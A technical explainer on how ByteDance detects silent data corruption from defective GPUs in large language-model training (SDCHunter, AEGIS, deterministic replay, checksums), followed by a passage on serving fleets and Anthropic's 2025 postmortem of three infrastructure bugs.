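Only machine 13 belongs to both failing groups. Two rounds are enough for a cluster of any size, as long as there are at least as many groups as machines in each group. Meta's method of halving the suspects takes 11 rounds for 2,048 machines.

However, the fault has to appear in both rounds. If it appears in half of all replays, both rounds will catch it only a quarter of the time. Two faulty machines can also leave up to four suspects, although ByteDance says an SDC incident typically involves only one faulty machine. In the two large jobs, ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average to resolve a NaN, and two hours at most. Engineers had once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find a GPU with SDC.

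### Removing the whole group

When a job hangs or slows down, ByteRobust removes a group of machines and restarts the job without first finding the exact faulty one. It collects a stack trace (a list of the functions in progress) from each process. Most machines show the same trace, so ByteRobust treats the others as suspects and removes every machine in the pipeline or other group they share.

In a job on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust removes a whole pipeline of about eight machines, though usually only one or two are faulty. Removing the six or seven healthy machines is still worthwhile, because making the whole job wait for an hour wastes 9,600 GPU-hours, as much as leaving seven eight-GPU machines idle for about a week.

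In one case, a job hung while engineers were evaluating the model. ByteRobust removed six machines, and the job restarted. Several days of background stress tests later showed that two of the six had defective arithmetic units.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, ten had failed offline tests that used production workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs. The team also recorded when confirmed cases first came to light:

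| First detected SDC | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Burn-in tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of use | 25% |
| By six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Alibaba, by contrast, found 90 percent of its faulty CPUs before they entered production. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPUs wear out. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The error rate usually rose once a GPU had started to fail.

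Wear is a plausible explanation, but these dates show only when the faults were detected. A fault that very rarely causes errors could have been present from the start and gone unnoticed for a year. Either way, a test on arrival would have missed most of these GPUs.

The first error appeared in matrix multiplication on four GPUs, in a mixture-of-experts operation on four and in attention on three. The other 12 GPUs failed first in one of six other kinds of operation. The researchers then tested the four with faulty matrix multiplication in different number formats:

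| GPU | General units, 32-bit | General units, 64-bit | Tensor cores, bfloat16 and FP16 | Tensor cores, TF32 and 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

All four GPUs worked correctly in bfloat16, the usual format for the large multiplications in training, so a stress test in that format alone would have missed their faults. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the units for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers fail more often because they are larger and more complex, but four GPUs are too few to establish this.

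The errors could also depend on the numbers being multiplied. When the researchers repeated 32-bit matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs, two made errors across the whole range of inputs, but the third made them only within certain bands of values. Its errors were smaller than 0.001, while another GPU's reached the thousands. Such small errors can disappear in later rounding or leave a slight bias in the result.

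Hardware readings gave no useful warning. ECC error counts did not correlate with SDC, and clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters, status registers and the processor's own error reports looked the same as on healthy GPUs. At least one faulty GPU was visibly slow, taking 50 times as long as normal on 64-bit multiplications, all of which it got wrong. But language models rarely use 64-bit arithmetic, so ordinary monitoring of a training job would be unlikely to reveal the slowdown.

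### A false shape error and ten identical runs

Some of these GPUs caused failures that looked like software bugs. One job crashed with a "shape mismatch", an error that occurs when two blocks of numbers have incompatible dimensions. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each word to one or more of several sub-networks, called experts. The program first counts the words for each expert and then fills in a table showing where each word goes.

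Suppose the program has to send four words to two experts, two to each. If a faulty GPU fails to write one entry in the table, the program collects only three words, although the counts still add up to four. It crashes when it tries to divide the words between the experts, even though that line of code is correct. The error happened in an earlier operation that gave no warning.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, possibly the same one. OpGuard is a ByteDance tool that compares two training runs to find the first operation where they differ. A flipped bit had sent a word to the wrong expert, causing a shape error about 30 operations later. Engineers took 14 days to find the cause by hand and about half an hour with the tool, most of it spent confirming that the hardware was at fault.

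In the second case Zheng and colleagues describe, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the third or fourth. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps than before. A software bug usually causes failures at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, took the affected servers offline and found a defective GPU.

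Their guess was right, but irregular failures are weak evidence of a hardware fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a training run on about a thousand GPUs whose symptoms also appeared at different steps when engineers repeated it. The cause was a race condition, a software bug in which the result depends on the order in which parallel tasks finish. To tell a bug like this from a hardware fault, engineers need to know that healthy hardware would give the same bits every time.

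### Making healthy machines agree

Ordinary training does not have this property because parallel units add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

ByteDance makes its training deterministic in several ways:

- It records the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so that a replay can repeat them.
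- It stops software libraries from choosing whichever calculation method seems fastest at the moment.
- It rewrites some operations so that they always add numbers in the same order.
- It fixes the order in which GPUs combine results over the network. Otherwise, a failed network card could change the route and with it the order of the additions.

These settings stay on throughout production training. A ByteDance replay uses the same operations in the same order as the original job, which the deterministic test that Salpekar and colleagues describe at Meta does not. The replay is therefore more likely to exercise the defective circuit.

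Zheng and colleagues report that determinism changes the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cuts debugging time by 70 percent. The effect on step time is surprisingly small. *DASH* (2026), a paper on deterministic attention, finds that the deterministic version of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, can lose up to 37.9 percent of its speed in the backward pass. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic backward pass takes 24 percent longer for FlashAttention-3 and 19 percent longer for its successor.

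Attention is only part of a training step, and better code can remove most of the slowdown caused by determinism. With the deterministic method in *FoldAttention*, a full training step for a billion-weight model takes within 0.5 percent of its usual time. ByteDance wrote some of its own deterministic operations, which may explain its result. A company that only switched on the standard deterministic settings could lose much more speed.

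### SDCHunter, step by step

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter on top of deterministic training. It starts when engineers or monitoring software detect a problem, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash.

First, SDCHunter reloads the latest checkpoint and splits the cluster in half. Each half contains many groups of machines, and each group holds a full copy of the model. Both halves train on the same data, so every batch goes through one group in each half.

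At each boundary between pipeline stages, the software computes a hash, a kind of checksum, of the numbers passing through. A made-up example shows how the hashes for one batch reveal the fault:

| Group | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the first half | 24 | 90 | 31 |
| B, in the second half | 24 | 76 | 58 |
| C, on spare machines | 24 | 90 | 31 |

A and B first disagree after stage 2. Their results also differ after stage 3, but that may be only because their third stages received different inputs. Comparing two groups doesn't show which is right, so SDCHunter runs the batch on a third group, C. C agrees with A, so the fault is in B's second stage.

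SDCHunter now removes group B, and the job resumes from a verified checkpoint on the remaining machines. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps. The paper reports that the job resumes in under an hour, but it is unclear whether that always includes the search, since the paper also says the faulty stage is found "within hours".

The second phase runs offline. SDCHunter repeats the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate result, layer by layer. The first mismatch shows which operation went wrong and which GPU ran it. Engineers test this GPU with Nvidia's tools and, if it passes, replay the recorded work on it repeatedly until the error returns. Finding and confirming the faulty GPU takes less than an hour.

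The two phases exist because detailed checks are slow:

| Where the program computes hashes | Extra time |
|---|---|
| At communication between GPUs | 4.3% |
| After each layer | 36.6% |
| After each operation | 683.9% |

Detailed checks can also hide the fault. When the researchers added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, both produced fewer errors, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chip. Ma and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they kept copying data between nodes. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter lengthened the original training process by 1.1 to 3.9 percent.

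A hash is much shorter than the data it represents, so some errors can leave it unchanged. *OpGuard* uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The XOR of 0101 and 0011 is 0110. If a fault flips the last bit of both numbers, they become 0100 and 0010, and their XOR is still 0110. Swapping the two numbers would also leave the XOR unchanged. A damaged circuit that flips the same bit in many values could cause errors that cancel out, but the next operations would probably turn them into a visible mismatch. Zhou and colleagues saw no accidental matches in millions of trials.

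SDCHunter uses the real model, checkpoint and training data. Zheng and colleagues decided against a smaller test model because it would not reproduce the operations and number ranges that trigger rare faults. The test therefore requires the actual weights on the suspect machines, so an operator without access to them could not run it.

The replay also has to use the same machines. Zhou and colleagues describe a job that failed on 1,024 machines but not when engineers replayed it on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them. Changing the size of a job can also alter the results on healthy hardware. In one of ByteDance's tests, moving from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. SDCHunter avoids this by changing only the number of groups and keeping the work within each group the same.

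### Forty GPUs and the missing denominator

By the time the paper appeared in July 2026, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. The table compares it with other methods on confirmed defective GPUs and on errors the researchers injected into training.

| Method | Confirmed GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's EUD | 30% | – |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | – |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% | – |
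| Monitoring the loss and the size of the gradient | 25% | 16–17% |
| Monitoring the optimizer's stored values | 50% | 33% |
| Hardware Sentinel, adapted from Meta's method | 17.5% | – |
| Comparing every number in full | 100% | 100% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

The percentages for confirmed GPUs all correspond to whole numbers out of 40, which suggests that the test set was the same 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had found. If so, its score of 100 percent was guaranteed. Even if other methods found some of the GPUs, the set contains only GPUs already confirmed as faulty. The true recall is unknown because nobody knows how many defective GPUs remain in the cluster. The 91 percent for injected faults is a fairer measure, but the researchers chose those faults, and real ones may be harder to detect.

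SDCHunter starts a replay only after an alarm, so it also cannot find a faulty GPU that never causes a visible problem. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, some nodes changed a model's weights without disturbing the loss, and those nodes might never have triggered a replay.

The comparison is still strong evidence that standard tests miss many faulty GPUs. If the set had 40 GPUs, EUD missed 28 of them and GPU-Burn missed 32. ByteDance's earlier paper gives EUD a recall of 70 percent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues also report 21 machines with SDC that had all passed the vendor's checks before training. These machines show that the checks miss some faults, but they can't be used to estimate what share, because ByteDance removes any machine that fails the checks before a job starts.

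Vendor tests can themselves cause problems. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to an EUD run that had removed a setting for the GPUs' clock speed.

### Why short tests miss rare faults

Zheng and colleagues measured how often each defective GPU gave a wrong result when they replayed the work that had raised the alarm. The rate ranged from 100 percent of replays to one in 100 million. This range alone would explain why many tests miss defective GPUs.

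Suppose a fault appears with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs all look normal is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the fault at least once, an engineer needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The last step works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For the range that ByteDance found, this gives:

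| Chance of an error per run | Runs needed | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 minute |
| 10% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 2 days |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.000001% | About 300 million | 570 years |

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a fault that was relatively easy to reproduce. They trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU under identical settings, and the loss went wrong only once. If the true rate was 2 percent, an engineer would need about 150 runs to be reasonably sure of catching the fault.

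Long searches quickly come to require too much computing on a large cluster. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding one GPU with an error rate of 0.01 percent through ByteRobust's kind of replay would take as much computing as 2.9 complete training runs. This agrees with the formula if each replay uses about a hundredth of a percent of the computing in a training run.

The rarest faults are practical to study only by repeating a small part of a training step. Nobody could repeat a full step 300 million times, so the lowest fault rates probably refer to single operations. If an operation takes a millisecond, 300 million repetitions take about three and a half days. But the engineer has to know which operation to repeat and with which input values, and can't learn that from a general stress test.

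A fault this rare can still affect training. A program that runs the vulnerable operation 1,000 times per step for 100,000 steps runs it 100 million times, so a GPU with an error rate of one in 100 million would make one error on average.

The same arithmetic limits SDCHunter. If a fault appears in 1 percent of steps, a replay of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of catching it. At 0.1 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how such short replays exposed the rarest faults on their list. The offline tests, which can run for much longer, may have found some of them.

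ByteDance advises operators to record the work that triggered the alarm and replay it on the suspect GPU for as long as necessary, rather than clear the GPU just because it passed a test of fixed length.

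## ByteDance: checking the arithmetic while training runs

A second team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, built AEGIS, which checks calculations during normal training instead of starting only after an alarm, as SDCHunter does. Lei and colleagues report that it found 18 incidents of silent data corruption (SDC) in production over 35 million GPU-hours, and that only three had caused a visible failure.

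### A quick test and a slower one

Immediately after a calculation, AEGIS runs a test that takes little compute, and it repeats the calculation only if the test flags the result. Some false alarms are acceptable because the repeat exposes them. ByteDance's training is deterministic, so a healthy GPU gives exactly the same bits both times.

The quick test has to run at once because the training program soon overwrites the numbers involved, but the repeat can wait. AEGIS saves the few numbers it will need, queues the repeat and runs it when the GPU is idle. GPUs are often idle in pipeline training because each has to wait for results from the stages before and after its own. AEGIS also reserves a short, fixed period at the end of each training step for tasks still in the queue. If the repeat confirms an error, AEGIS reports the GPU, and engineers can restart the job without that GPU from an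 earlier checkpoint.

### Checking a multiplication by adding up rows

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and there is an old way to check it cheaply. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, credits it to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham. Let *A* and *B* be matrices and **1** a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Since the grouping of a matrix product doesn't affect the result,

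(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

The left side multiplies the two matrices and then sums each row of the product. The right side sums each row of *B* first and then multiplies *A* by the resulting column. Because the right side never uses the product *AB*, it provides a separate check on that product.

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty circuit flips one bit of the last number and returns 58. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15.

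| Row | The GPU's product | Sum of the row | *A*(*B***1**) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19, 22 | 41 | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 | 0 |
| 2 | 43, **58** | 101 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 | 8 |

Row 2 contains an error of 8. Adding up the columns in the same way would give a difference of 8 in column 2, which identifies the wrong entry. The check fails only if errors in the same row cancel, for example if one entry is 8 too high and another 8 too low.

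Computing the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check takes about 17 million, plus some additions, so it needs less than a thousandth of the arithmetic.

### Why 16-bit rounding hides faults

The two sums seldom agree exactly on a GPU because the hardware rounds its results, so the check needs a limit on how large a difference to tolerate. The usual limit depends on *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products that go into each entry and *u* is the relative rounding error of the number format. The derivation of this limit holds only if *Ku* is at most 0.01. For *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in a 32-bit format but about 32 in the 16-bit bfloat16 format. This is why Ma and colleagues had tried checksums only in 32-bit arithmetic.

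Between 512 and 1,024, for example, bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number, so 1,001 becomes 1,000. In a row of 4,096 entries of about this size, the rounding errors typically add up to about 75, so a fault that changes one entry by 50 would go unnoticed. In the common 32-bit format, the gaps between representable numbers in this range are 65,536 times smaller, and the same fault would be easy to detect.

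Lei and colleagues found a way to use the finer format without changing the training. Tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32-bit accumulators, rounding to 16 bits only when they store the result. AEGIS computes its row sums from the accumulators, before this rounding. The researchers tested this by adding errors of known size to randomly chosen values. The first column below gives each error's size as a multiple of the typical difference between the two sums on healthy hardware, measured with the 32-bit accumulators.

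| Relative size of the error | Found from 16-bit results | Found from 32-bit accumulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Results in production were consistent with this test, as the team was never able to locate an incident using checksums of 16-bit results. The 32-bit method still has a small gap. It adds up the numbers before the final rounding, so it would miss an error that occurs while the GPU rounds or stores the result.

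Other researchers have kept the 16-bit results and tried to choose a better threshold. Khosla measured the rounding noise on a healthy Nvidia T4, an older GPU, and set a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 76 percent of single bit flips in the exponent but none of 600 test cases with flips in the lowest fraction bits. *V-ABFT* (2026) adapts its threshold to the variance of the data. It gave no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting and caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits, but it caught a smaller share of flips in the lowest exponent bits. Such checks would be useful against very large errors, which are the most likely to disturb the loss.

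When a difference exceeds AEGIS's threshold, AEGIS queues a repeat and raises the threshold, for example to double its previous value. It lowers the threshold after a quiet period. This keeps a noisy stretch of training from filling the queue, but a small error could go undetected while the threshold is high.

### A check for attention

Attention can also be checked with a sum, because the shares it computes for each word must add up to one. Let *P* be the matrix of these shares, with one row per word, and let *V* hold the words' values. The output is *O* = *PV*.

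In the backward pass, the program receives *dO*, the gradient for the output, and computes the gradient for the values as *dV* = *P*ᵀ*dO*. Here *P*ᵀ is *P* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying from the left by **1**ᵀ, a row of ones, adds up each column:

**1**ᵀ*dV* = **1**ᵀ*P*ᵀ*dO* = (*P***1**)ᵀ*dO* = **1**ᵀ*dO*.

The last step works because each row of *P* sums to one, so *P***1** = **1**. The column sums of *dV* and *dO* must therefore be equal, and the program already has both matrices.

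If two words have the shares (0.75, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.8), and *dO* is a single column containing 4 and 10, then *dV* contains 0.75 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 and 0.25 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. Each column adds up to 14. If a faulty GPU uses 0.5 instead of 0.75, the first entry of *dV* becomes 4, and its total falls to 13.

But if the first word's shares became (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 14. A wrong score between a query and a key normally changes the shares without changing the total, and such faults did the most lasting damage in the TrainSDC experiments.

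AEGIS can catch many of these errors because FlashAttention, the attention program it monitors, stores only one scaling number per word instead of *P* and recomputes the scores in the backward pass. If a score is wrong in only one pass, the recomputed scores do not match the stored scaling number, and the shares do not add up to one. AEGIS misses errors that are identical in both passes.

### Comparing results that training computes twice

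Many training programs compute activations twice, as FlashAttention does with its scores. To save memory, they discard the activations after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. With deterministic software, the two versions should match bit for bit. AEGIS computes an XOR fingerprint of each, as OpGuard does, and compares the two. It doesn't have to allow for rounding, so it counts any mismatch as an error. The only extra work is computing and comparing the fingerprints.

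When several operations run in sequence, AEGIS takes a fingerprint only after the last, because an earlier error will normally change the final result too. The method also covers operations for which AEGIS has no checksum, such as RMSNorm, which rescales the activations. One of the faulty GPUs made errors in RMSNorm.

However, the same GPU computes both fingerprints and repeats any suspicious multiplication, so these methods, like Google's replays, can miss a circuit that makes the same mistake both times. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they found were erratic, meaning that the same work on the same GPU did not always go wrong. Most defective GPUs may behave this way, but these two methods could hardly have confirmed a fault that produced the same error every time.

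AEGIS also compares GPUs with one another. At the end of each step, GPUs doing the same work on different data exchange their checksum differences. AEGIS issues a warning if one GPU's difference is, for example, a million times the group's 90th percentile. This could reveal a GPU that is consistently wrong, but a warning does not prove that the hardware is faulty.

### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

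The 18 incidents involved 13 GPUs, so at least one GPU was behind several of them. The rates are:

| | Count | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SDC incidents | 18 | 0.51 |
| Faulty GPUs | 13 | 0.37 |
| Incidents that caused a visible failure | 3 | 0.09 |

At these rates, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days but a visible failure only about every seven weeks. Meta's rate of 0.28 for Llama 3 includes only errors that stopped the job, so the closest ByteDance figure is 0.09. Three events are too few to show that ByteDance's GPUs were any better. For every incident that caused a visible failure, five did not, so rates based on interrupted jobs may be several times too low.

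Tests on a GPU with a matrix-multiplication fault help explain why so many errors stay silent. The researchers repeated the same multiplication 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. The usual check for special values would catch only the infinity.

The rate of 0.51 is probably also too low, because AEGIS applied its checksums to only a sample of the calculations to limit the slowdown to 0.86 percent. In separate tests without sampling, on up to 1,024 GPUs, it slowed training by an average of about 1.6 percent with row sums and 2.4 percent with both row and column sums. Fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and warnings found six. Fingerprints found more partly because of the sampling and partly because they cover a wider range of operations.

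Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to removing faulty GPUs. That makes sense, although a constant rate would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance uses AEGIS alongside SDCHunter. The 13 GPUs that AEGIS found may therefore overlap with SDCHunter's 40, so adding the two numbers could count some GPUs twice.

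### A broken matrix unit and a flipped bit in memory

In one of the two cases that Lei and colleagues describe in detail, a GPU made errors in matrix multiplication. The researchers compared its output, a 768 by 2,048 matrix, with the correct result and found errors at regular intervals, mostly as four wrong numbers in a row. Tung and colleagues saw similar spacing in their simulated GPU.

The pattern suggested that one part of the chip was at fault. To find out which, the researchers added an instruction to read the number of the execution unit doing the work. Every error came from unit 94, which failed only on the instruction that multiplies and adds whole blocks of numbers. The same calculation gave correct results on the unit's ordinary arithmetic circuits.

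The failing instruction used bfloat16, so the 16-bit circuits can fail too, although Zheng and colleagues' four GPUs had all worked correctly in that format.

The second case involved HBM. The program saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass, but when it read the number back during the backward pass, one bit had changed from 0 to 1. The recomputed result no longer matched the original, and the fingerprints revealed the error. ECC should have corrected a single flipped bit, but it did not respond. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC may have failed.

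This conflicts with the view of the other ByteDance team, Zheng and colleagues, who write that ECC protects both CPU and GPU memory and that memory is not the source of the SDC they see. The two accounts would be compatible if the bit flipped between the arithmetic units and the memory cells, before the hardware computed the check bits or after it verified them, because ECC would not have detected the error. But the vendor's diagnostic tool also reported a memory fault on a GPU that produced SDC, which makes it hard to rule memory out. Memory faults were probably rare in this fleet, since only one of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues studied closely had one.

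### Why the vendor's tests found two machines out of eight

The researchers ran a training job ten times on each of the eight machines, all of which had shown SDC before. AEGIS found an error on every machine, although no single one of its methods caught all eight. As with SDCHunter, the perfect score covers only machines already known to be faulty. The vendor's diagnostics took hours and found two of the eight.

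ByteDance has now published three different figures for the recall of vendor diagnostics:

| Source | Recall | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 70% | GPUs in production, number not given |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30% | Confirmed defective GPUs, probably 40 |
| Lei and colleagues | 25% | Eight machines that had passed screening |

The gap between the first and last figures is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tests found 70 percent of faulty machines in any group, the probability of finding two or fewer out of eight would be about 1 percent.

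Lei and colleagues think the cause is ByteDance's screening of GPUs before they enter production. Suppose 100 GPUs are defective and the tests find 70 of them. The 30 that go into service are the ones the tests missed, so running the same tests again may find very few of them. The tests might still find some, because faults come and go and can get worse with use. The 30 percent that Zheng and colleagues report also fits this explanation, since many of their GPUs had reached production before anyone noticed a fault.

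The 70 percent figure may be reasonable for a first screening, but it has little support. Wan and colleagues do not explain how they measured it, and Lei and colleagues only repeat their figure. For a machine that has passed screening and later comes under suspicion, 25 to 30 percent is the better guide.

Vendor tests can also flag healthy hardware. Wan and colleagues report that false alarms from Nvidia's EUD led ByteDance to remove good machines and stress-test them, though the effect on the cluster was minor.

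### False alarms, missed faults and a reboot

AEGIS's comparison between GPUs produced 21 warnings in addition to the confirmed reports. Eleven came from GPUs whose faults the engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but offline tests never triggered an error on it. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. The paper does not account for the remaining one.

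Even a confirmed mismatch can come from a software bug rather than faulty hardware. In one case, the training software read invalid input and then wrote outside its own area of memory, which made a recomputed result differ from the original. Engineers therefore have to rule out a software bug before they replace a GPU.

To look for faults that AEGIS had missed, the team regularly replayed deterministic training jobs and investigated unexpected crashes and NaNs. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main transformer layers, where AEGIS had no checks. AEGIS also doesn't check some simple elementwise operations. In total, it found 13 of the 14 faulty GPUs that the team knew about. The true share could be lower, since the replays might also miss faults that appear very rarely. The team saw no SDC from communication between GPUs, which it attributes to the links' existing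 error checks.

All the confirmed faults recurred on the same GPUs, but the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. The vendor's tool had reported a memory fault on one GPU, but after a reboot the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, AEGIS caught it, and the tool reported the same fault. Operators often reset or reboot a machine before they test it, and in a case like this they would return a defective GPU to service.

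### What the checks store

AEGIS needs to save very little data to repeat a suspicious calculation. In most multiplications, *B* contains the model's weights, which stay in the GPU's memory anyway, so AEGIS saves only the row of *A* with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the result. When the program computes gradients for the weights, it may discard both inputs soon afterwards, so AEGIS saves one row of *A*, one column of *B* and the entry of the result where they meet. Verifying the attention check takes more data because the GPU has to repeat the whole backward calculation for attention. For work that training does twice, AEGIS needs only two fingerprints.

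AEGIS also records the name of the operation, the type of check and the position of the suspicious row or column. It sends only the checksum differences from one GPU to another. When it confirms an error, it sends a report that identifies the device and the calculation. No one could reconstruct the weights from these differences or the report.

The saved rows are more sensitive. Each pair contains an input to a weight matrix and the corresponding output, so someone who collected enough independent pairs for the same matrix could solve for its weights, apart from rounding errors. A matrix with 4,096 inputs would require 4,096 such pairs, all from a period when the weights did not change. AEGIS can do its checks without exporting these rows, but a version that sent them to an outside diagnostic service would gradually reveal parts of the model.

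## Serving fleets: faulty hardware and wrong answers to users

A serving fleet is a group of machines that run a finished model to answer users' requests. It lacks most of the signals that reveal silent data corruption (SDC) in training. Serving has no loss curve that could jump. It also has no backward pass, so the program does not compute its activations twice, and the fingerprint comparison behind most of AEGIS's findings is impossible. Two different answers to the same question do not prove a fault, because the program normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely ones. The answers go straight to users, who may be unable to tell when one is wrong.

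Serving is easier to check in one respect because the weights don't change, even when the server gives a wrong answer. A fingerprint of the weights should therefore stay the same for as long as the server runs. But this check only covers stored data, and a GPU can still multiply intact weights incorrectly.

### How an average hides a bad replica

Operators run many copies of a model, called replicas, each on one or more GPUs. Suppose 1,000 replicas share the traffic equally, and a faulty GPU in one of them spoils 10 percent of its answers. Only one answer in 10,000 across the service is affected. If the model normally gets 80 percent of test questions right, the fault has this effect:

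| Answers graded | Normal score | Score with the fault | Answers needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all 1,000 replicas together | 80% | 79.992% | 100 million |
| From the faulty replica alone | 80% | 72% | 100 |

The last column gives the number of answers at which the fall in the score is twice its standard error, about the least that would stand out from chance:

*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

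where *p* is the normal score and *d* is the fall. For the faulty replica, this is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.08² = 100. The fall in the overall average is 1,000 times smaller, so noticing it takes a million times as many answers.

An operator who grades each replica separately needs about 100 answers from each, or 100,000 in all. About 23 healthy replicas would score as badly as a faulty one by chance, so the operator must retest the low scorers. The operator also needs a record of which replica produced each answer.

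### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The best public account of wrong answers from a serving fleet concerns software and configuration faults, not defective hardware. It is useful here because the engineers had to diagnose the faults with restricted access to the evidence. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, serves them on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year:

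| Fault | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The service sent requests to servers set up for much longer prompts | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers made unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug made the program drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 to September 4 |
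| The same compiler bug (probable) | Opus 3 | August 25 to September 12 |

The routing fault affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the service spread requests across servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. After one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18 percent.

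The wrong TPU setting produced more obvious symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.

The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and this one made the chip do some operations in 32-bit arithmetic although the model used bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4001, for example, are tied in bfloat16 because both numbers round to the same value, but they stay distinct in a 32-bit format. Two parts of the program could therefore pick different tokens as the most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token from the list of candidates.

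Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

From the outside, this bug would have looked much like an intermittent hardware fault. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Similarly, heavy monitoring made ByteDance's defective GPUs produce fewer errors. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

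The routing fault was active for 24 days before complaints rose sharply on August 29. Anthropic had a fix six days later but took until September 18 to apply it everywhere. The company gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints with the load-balancing change.

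Another reason was that Anthropic's internal privacy controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls kept engineers from examining the failed exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

The case is good evidence that restricted access to user conversations can slow a diagnosis, but Anthropic does not estimate how many days it added. Better tests might have made the conversations unnecessary, because a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program at a time, can check the token-selection code without user data. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one commenter, Mike Hearn, thought the most interesting thing was the apparent absence of unit tests.

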